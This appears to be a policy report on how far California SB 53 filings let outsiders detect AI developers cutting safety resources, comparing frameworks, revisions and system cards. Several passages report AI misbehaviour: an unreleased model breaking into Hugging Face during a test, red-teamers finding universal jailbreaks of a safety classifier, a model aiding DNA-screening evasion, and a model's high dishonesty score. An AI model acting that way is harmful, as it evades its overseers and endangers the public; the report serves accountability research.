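# What California SB 53 Filings Can and Cannot Show About Safety Resource Trade-offs

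## What SB 53 requires, and what would count as a safety trade-off

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. These companies must publish an account of how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and a report with each new model. They must also send the state periodic risk summaries and reports of serious incidents. Here, "filing" refers to all four documents, although companies post the first two on their own websites rather than submitting them to an agency.

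Readers often want to know whether an outsider can tell from the filings if a developer cut safety work to save money or time, a question the act never mentions. Some of this concern comes from within the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to California lawmakers in support of the bill, and its letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislative staff's analysis of 11 September. Anthropic wrote that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" safety and disclosure in order to compete, but it named no company that had done so.

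### Four things an outsider would need

A safety resource trade-off is a decision to give safety work more or less money, staff, computing power or time because of what that work costs something else, such as release speed or revenue. Showing that one took place takes four pieces of information:

1. the resource the developer gave (days of testing, number of staff, dollars, computing hours);
2. the resource the work needed, or the amount that comparable work received before;
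3. the competing aim, such as a launch date or a revenue target;
4. a link between them, meaning evidence that the competing aim is the reason the resource was what it was.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives outside testers six days with a new model before release. The number alone isn't enough to tell whether that is adequate. If the same testers had a month with the previous model, the drop needs explaining, and a rival's launch of a competing product that week would be a plausible motive. But the developer might have allowed six days because the new model barely differs from the old one, or because automated tests now finish in hours. Establishing the reason would take evidence such as a manager's message setting the test period to fit the launch, or testimony from whoever made the decision.

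Of the two yardsticks in the second item, the comparison with last time is easier to use, because dates and headcounts can show that a developer gave the work less than before. Whether the developer gave less than the work needed is a matter of expert judgement, and the field's methods are unsettled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called current techniques for evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc".

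A trade-off is not in itself misconduct. Every developer stops testing at some point, and Bommasani and colleagues observe that companies must reconcile several goals, including a return on investment. A developer that delays a profitable release to finish its tests has also made a trade-off, in favor of safety.

### Who has to file

The act has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations (single arithmetic steps), or who has begun training one and intends to pass that threshold. According to the enacted text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to an existing model, so a company can pass the threshold by building on a model that began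 below it.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so if an AI laboratory is part of a large technology group, the whole group's revenue counts toward the threshold.

Most of the duties that could bear on safety resources apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model: a website, contact details, the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not have to publish a description of its safety testing, yet a young company with a very large computing bill and little revenue may have more reason than most to economise on that testing.

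The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations also objected to the revenue test, arguing that small firms can build models as risky as those of large ones and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could also point to the Governor's own experts, who had warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. The Legislature knowingly accepted this gap, stating in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models may need further legislation later. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

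### What counts as catastrophic risk

Nearly everything the filings have to discuss depends on one defined term. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

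- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes three things from its definition of catastrophic risk: information from a model that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

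On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through a computer break-in, because a human is supervising. The bill's earlier wording would have covered it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of 16 July with the same title as the September one, shows a definition that included a model able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. That definition also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", not only from a single incident.

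The definition excludes a large area of safety work at AI companies, including work on biased decisions, sexual deepfakes and small-scale fraud. A developer could halve the staff assigned to these problems without having to disclose the cut in any filing.

### The four filings

| Filing | Author | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Status as a large frontier developer; any material change to the framework | In place at all times; review at least yearly; changed text and a justification within 30 days | Developer's own website | Yes, with redactions |
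| Transparency report | Frontier developer; a large one adds summaries of its risk assessments | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | Developer's own website | Yes, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No |
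| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES | No; from 2027 Cal OES sends the Legislature and Governor a yearly anonymised summary |

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a reporting portal that accepts internal-use summaries and incident reports, but not frameworks or transparency reports. Developers publish those two documents on their websites, and officials read them there like everyone else because no government agency routinely receives them. A system card (the public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that many developers already issue) can serve as the transparency report if it has the required contents.

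Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and went much further. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of complete shutdown before they began training. It also would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, required outside audits, and tied fines to the cost of the computing used in training. Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and asking for regulation with a firmer basis in evidence.

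He then convened a working group under three academics and policy experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out in June 2025 and proposed a "trust but verify" approach. It argued that developers know their own technology best, so the state can let them design their own safety practices, provided they disclose those practices and someone independent can check their claims. The report drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research had contradicted what they told the public, and described transparency without verification as "often insufficient".

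Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 on this plan. His press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and so put competitors on a level footing. The July text came closer than any later version to requiring the facts needed to identify a safety trade-off. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, each transparency report would have stated how much time and access outside testers had before release, whether they were independent, and what constraints the developer placed on them. Time and access are resources that a developer gives to testing. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments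 it used. Those reasons might have shown a link to a competing aim, at least if the developer was candid. The committee's amendments added yearly outside audits from 2030.

None of this survived into the enacted law, which requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". By the 5 September version, the bill had lost the audits, and its revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General could no longer change by regulation which developers the law covers. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, assessments of internal use would no longer be public, and the maximum penalty fell. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported for the San Francisco Public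 Press that the law was weakened after the technology industry lobbied against it. At least one change strengthened the bill by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people to 50.

The enacted law therefore relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. This had not changed by late 2026, when *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) surveyed the state's newer audit laws and found that none requires a developer to undergo an audit. An executive order in September 2026 had asked state agencies for proposals on making independent verification mandatory.

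### What the Legislature wanted from the filings

It is fair to fault SB 53 only for missing its own aims, which its opening findings set out. The Legislature found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough. It wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. It expected greater transparency to advance accountability, competition and public trust, and it wanted incident reports so that authorities could respond to emerging dangers. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) emphasizes this last aim, the state's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists what the act does under five headings, from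 transparency to whistleblower protection, none of which covers a developer's spending on safety.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, presents the act as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. In this account, the filings are meant to build up evidence about AI risks that later laws can draw on. It is partly the architects' own account, because the paper's co-authors include Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report. Even so, the paper acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

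The findings don't list money, staffing or schedules among the things developers should disclose. The closest they come is the final finding, that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Due care takes money and time, but the Legislature stated it as a hope and attached no reporting duty to it. Another declared aim, standardized reporting, is relevant to trade-offs because it would let readers compare a developer's safety effort with another developer's or with its own from the previous year. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, and that developers' existing model reports varied widely in detail.

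The working group wanted companies to disclose more than SB 53 requires. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that good disclosure should reveal, among other things, the motivations behind a company's key decisions, the evidence that justified them, and their costs and benefits. A law that required all of this would have provided much of the information for the four-part test. The Legislature required companies to disclose the evidence, in the form of risk assessments and their results, but not the motivations or the costs.

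## Published frontier AI frameworks

The frontier AI framework is the only one of the four filings that commits a developer to future conduct, because the developer must follow it. An outsider can compare the commitments in it with what the developer later does, or with the previous year's commitments. Either comparison could reveal a cut in safety work if the commitments are specific enough to show whether the developer has broken them.

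### The ten required matters

Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code lists ten topics that a framework must cover. Four directly require staff, money or time: review before deployment, third-party assessment, security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and internal governance.

| Matter the framework must describe | Bearing on resources |
|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Slight |
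| 2. Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Indirect: the threshold decides when expensive safeguards become necessary |
| 3. Mitigations that follow from the assessments | Indirect: safeguards take engineering work and computing power |
| 4. Review of assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Direct: time before launch, and someone with authority to delay it |
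| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Direct: fees, access and testing time |
| 6. Updates to the framework, and the test for when a modified model needs a new report | Indirect: the test affects how often reports fall due |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Direct: security staff and equipment, and slower work for researchers |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | Indirect: staff on call |
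| 9. Internal governance to ensure that the developer carries out these processes | Direct: senior staff and decision rights |
| 10. Risk from the developer's own use of its models | Indirect: monitoring takes computing power |

The act requires little detail on any of these. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each matter, and the act sets no minimum. A company could cover the fifth matter by writing that it brings in outside testers when it thinks them useful, without giving a number of days or a rule for what happens if they object. Once it has published the framework, though, the company must "implement" and "comply with" it or risk a civil penalty. A promise to give outside testers thirty days would become a legal duty, but a company faces no penalty for leaving the promise out. A cautious lawyer would therefore remove the figures that could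 help an outsider identify a trade-off.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called this freedom arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball has since joined OpenAI. Ziosi and co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

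### Two sets of documents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Several companies had safety policies before California required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies use separate documents for their SB 53 filings. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose in December 2025, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the RSP as "our voluntary framework". OpenAI's filing is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, which also serves as the company's public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

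The other three companies compared here, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), each appear to rely on one document. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, lists no separate compliance document for any of them.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to this division. In Gallagher's account, Anthropic's compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, which leaves the binding commitments vague and the detailed ones voluntary. SB 53 still applies to the voluntary policies in part, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers them wherever a developer makes them. But a company that doesn't treat its voluntary policy as its "frontier AI framework" can loosen that policy without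 accepting that SB 53 requires it to justify the change publicly. The act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which seems to fit the voluntary policies too.

### Who decides, and after how much testing

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's capabilities and safeguards, then "makes recommendations to OpenAI Leadership" on whether to deploy it. Leadership, which is also responsible for revenue and launch dates, makes the decision. If leadership overruled a recommendation to wait, that would be strong evidence of a trade-off, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose the disagreement. OpenAI's statutory framework adds little and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on deployment decisions.

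OpenAI's framework contains even less on staffing. It lists the Head of Preparedness among the executives who may propose changes to the framework, but gives no headcount for the safety teams, no budget and no minimum testing period. The omission became relevant within three months. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. Since OpenAI doesn't commit in the framework to having any particular team, a reader can't use it to settle the dispute or to judge whether a reorganisation breached a commitment.

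Google DeepMind has made it harder to trace who has the authority to make decisions under its framework. Zhu records that it replaced the names of three councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". An outsider could ask whether a named council had approved a release, and an employee could testify that it hadn't, but the new wording makes it less clear whom to ask about. Anthropic has been more specific than its peers. It has had a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the duty to appoint one among the procedural commitments that lasted through version 2.2.

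OpenAI promises "a suite of scalable evaluations" before deployment. It also takes account of expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behavior) and "resource-intensive third party evaluations", but it doesn't commit to spending a set number of days on any of this. Nor does it commit to consulting outside experts, whose input it "may solicit". For models that the EU regulates, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its risk report, and it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That may be sensible, since the new model will need its own report, but it also allows OpenAI to skip a piece of safety work because of its launch schedule.

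Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training scale adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. Zhu found that version 3.0 replaced those triggers with risk reports every three to six months, and that Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the fourfold rule. Such schedules show how often a company plans to assess its models, but not how many people will do the work or how long they will spend on it.

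The conditions for stopping vary more. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies shared. The clearest stopping rule in OpenAI's filing applies to release. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" until further measures reduce it enough. OpenAI also says that a model within acceptable levels may be approved for continued development and internal use, but doesn't say that work stops on a model outside them. OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a holistic judgment, so a reader couldn't easily tell whether a release had met the standard or OpenAI had relaxed it.

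OpenAI's filing is most explicit about resources in its discussion of security. OpenAI writes that its security program applies a risk-based approach "to allocate resources effectively". Every security program has to ration its resources, and readers can't tell from this sentence what went unfunded.

This vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open scientific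 problems.

The governance scores matter most for understanding trade-offs, because other high-risk industries use independent oversight to keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, compared with a median of zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as a pause, and that it was often unclear who made the final decision.

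These percentages measure what companies wrote down, so a firm with good safety practices but a document with little detail scores badly. The benchmark comes from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, and the scoring involves judgment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all revised their documents since the paper appeared.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made some safety commitments depend on what rivals do. These clauses are the closest any company has come in a published policy to admitting that competition can change how much safety it provides.

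Anthropic's framework is the most far-reaching. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training a model if the model became too capable for the company's security measures. In version 3.0, as Zhu quotes it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Version 3.4 (July 2026) still has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

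A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities (the framework's two levels of serious danger) without comparable protection. The statutory framework contains no such clause. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, lets the company consider marginal risk (the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose) when it decides on deployment. According to Zhu, version 2.0 had no such provision.

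A reasonable argument for these provisions is that if a rival already offers the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, a company that withholds it loses customers and prevents little harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry. One company could loosen a safeguard because a second lacks it, and a third could then cite the first to justify doing the same.

Under the four-part test, a competitor clause states the competing aim and a possible link between that aim and the safeguards, but only as a hypothetical. To show a trade-off, an outsider would need to know that the company had invoked the clause and what it cut as a result. Anthropic's condition depends on the company's own belief about its lead, and SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to announce when that belief changes.

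### The 30-day rule and what it leaves out

A large developer that makes a material modification to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The act doesn't define "material" or specify what a justification must contain. It doesn't require a list of the changes or continued access to the old version, and it doesn't forbid a weaker framework. It is also unclear which text binds the developer in the meantime. A developer that loosened a rule, released a model the next day and explained the change four weeks later would have a fair argument that it had complied.

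Anthropic's statutory framework goes beyond the act's requirements by including an itemised changelog. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry includes a justification but doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser. Zhu couldn't check because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them.

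Zhu measured how common this problem is by calculating the share of material changes to a framework's commitments that a reader could identify from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments, recording whether each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, moved to another document, been removed or been added. A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

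Eight of the pairs came with some account from the developer, and these pairs contained 392 material changes. On the strict measure, 64% of the changes were silent, meaning the account didn't fully identify them. That figure includes changes for which a company mentioned the general subject but left out the direction or substance. Without them, the figure is 30%. Zhu also found that 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments.

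Long explanations were not always complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its RSP ran to more than 14,000 words but fully identified only 28 of 86 material changes. A redline, or marked-up copy, shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight RSP revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction.

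The exact percentages are less certain than the general finding. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu over whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but their strict rates for the sample, 52% and 55%, were close to Zhu's 58%. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the overall figure from 64% to 49%.

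For Anthropic and OpenAI, Zhu traced the voluntary policies, not the SB 53 filings, so the results don't measure how well those two companies follow the 30-day rule. There is also no sign that the law made companies more forthcoming in general. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed after, but the difference means little with so few revisions.

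### Pressure or learning

When companies weaken a commitment, they usually say experience led them to do so, while critics usually attribute the change to competition. The cases below all come from Zhu's collection and together cover all five companies.

| Revision | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay as needed while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes |
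| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta to 2 (April 2025) | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold at a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | Partly: the company reported that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
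| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if tested mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Yes |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie | Acceptance criteria without that number | No account of the revision |

A weakened commitment is evidence of pressure only to the extent that pressure is more likely than new knowledge to lead a company to weaken it. Meta may have loosened its rule because safeguards improved or because it wanted to release a model, and the text would be the same either way. Google DeepMind may have weakened its commitment because it found that nobody could measure a doubling of AI progress.

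The 75% figure seems to favor pressure as the explanation, since honest corrections should strengthen some commitments and weaken others. But companies wrote their first policies before they had much experience applying them, and if they promised too much, honest corrections would mostly be weakenings. The figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting those as strengthenings would lower the share of weakenings to about 48% of all changes. Zhu also counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening.

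Which changes developers announce is a little more informative. In its April 2026 revision, Google DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. It fully announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings. Zhu compares the general tendency to announce strengthenings more than weakenings to the way some organisations show outsiders a formal structure while doing something else, but does not infer intent, because changelog writers may just be keen on the new measures. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also nearly disappears, to 33% against 30%, if a partial announcement counts as disclosure.

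The best evidence of motive comes from people inside a company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since an honest finding of danger could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who collected both remarks, also cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Pressure and learning are hard to separate in Anthropic's case, because the company changed its rule after learning that the rule was hard to keep under competition.

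xAI's case is murkier. It published its limit on dishonesty in August 2025. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. By the end of June 2026 the number had gone. A company under pressure would do this, and so would one that had concluded the test was a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The statutory justification exists to help readers with exactly this kind of question, yet Zhu, who counted 44 material changes in the June revision, found no changelog, post or statement explaining it. If those changes amounted to a material modification of the framework as a whole, xAI owed the public a justification by 30 July.

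Regulation can lead a developer to reduce its commitments, as appears to have happened at Microsoft. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and Microsoft's changelog described the change only as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

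Learning can be easier to recognise when it makes a company stricter, because the company has little reason to hide the resources this takes. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI hadn't been running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. It also paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

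That account describes a mistake and its remedy, and shows OpenAI giving up speed for safety. None of this was in the statutory framework that OpenAI had published in May. In that framework's section on security, the company wrote that "environments are continuously monitored". According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working in late September on a framework to codify its new practices.

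## Release reports, and how they compare with the framework

A framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so it can't show how much testing any one of them received. The transparency report covers a single model, and in it a large developer explains how it applied its framework to that model. The developer publishes this report by launch day, when the pressure to cut testing short is probably greatest.

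### Seven basic items and four summaries

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven items about a new model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they are:

1. the developer's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use.

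Only the release date has any bearing on resources, and it shows how often a company launches models, not how it prepared them. A large frontier developer must add summaries of four other things:

1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out on the model under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

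Most items on this second list refer back to the framework, so a developer with a vague framework has less to report. For example, a developer that never promised a minimum testing period doesn't have to report whether it met one. The item on the extent of outside evaluators' involvement doesn't depend on the framework, but the act doesn't define "extent", so a sentence naming the evaluators might be enough.

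A developer can put all of this in a larger document such as a system card, and the act doesn't require it to mark which passages it wrote to comply, so the required summaries can be hard to pick out. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapter on preparedness, OpenAI's term for its work on the most severe risks, begins on page 71, after chapters on subjects such as health advice and factual errors.

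Readers also can't credit the law with everything in a card, because companies were publishing safety tests before it took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on openness, and the average was about 41 out of 100. The companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but said little about their methods, and only some let outsiders test a model before release.

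### Publication on launch day

SB 53 lets a developer publish the report when it releases the model, so the public has no right to read it beforehand. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched the GPT-6.2 models. Two detailed readings, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed four days later. An outsider who found a serious gap in the testing would have reported it after the models were already in use.

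A developer can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and changed its section on alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) six days later. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and expanded on their limitations. It also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", so readers on launch day had seen a less qualified account. OpenAI may have rushed the first version, or it may have responded to good questions. The log fits either explanation. The act has no rule on revising a transparency report, so OpenAI went beyond its duty by logging the change.

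The timing rule applies only to a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and each large developer explains in its own framework what counts as a substantial modification. In a case Gallagher describes, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems, on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

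If that suspicion is right, Google published its report a week late. That wouldn't show that it tested less. Google may have done the additional tests thoroughly and been late only in publishing the report.

### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 came in two versions, Astra and the cheaper Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risk. Models with such severe ratings should ideally get a lot of testing. The clearest evidence of how much time one group of testers had is in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), where SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological misuse, gave its testing dates.

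| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, candidates for launch | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

In the first four days, SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get around the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI had switched off its separate biological filters for this test to see what the model itself would refuse. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but this one refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary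 user would have had to defeat the filters to benefit from the weakness.

This is evidence that OpenAI left enough time for an outside test to change the product. But SecureBio had only a week with the later versions, the launch candidates, before delivering its report on a Friday, and OpenAI launched the following Tuesday. Whether a week was too short depends on how much had changed since October and how long SecureBio had with comparable models. The dates also don't show whether OpenAI moved the launch to make time for the repair, which would have been a trade-off in favor of safety, or fitted the repair into a launch date it had already chosen.

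The card also shows some of the effort that went into testing. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built it from 21 unpublished results collected from seven academics, enough for only a rough conclusion. For another test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory. Both took money and staff time, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI added them to its older tests or used them to replace some.

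Some outside results came out later still. The UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. The institute reported that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network to attack. It may well have run the tests before the launch and taken time to write them up, so the paper's date is only weak evidence that OpenAI released the model before the testing was complete.

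### Hours, skipped tests and known weaknesses

A card can contain much finer detail about resources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February for a model that writes software, reports that testers spent 3,526 hours in two campaigns attacking one of the model's safeguards, the Safety Reasoner. This is a second model that checks conversations for dangerous cybersecurity content.

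In 1,375 of those hours, they looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that reliably get prohibited answers to many different requests. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. In the other 2,151 hours, they looked for dangerous content that the Safety Reasoner failed to block, and confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were "not blocking" and could be fixed later because other safeguards would still hinder attackers. It disclosed that it launched with these fixes unfinished. OpenAI justified this timing by the level of risk, and the figures can't show whether the launch date also influenced the decision.

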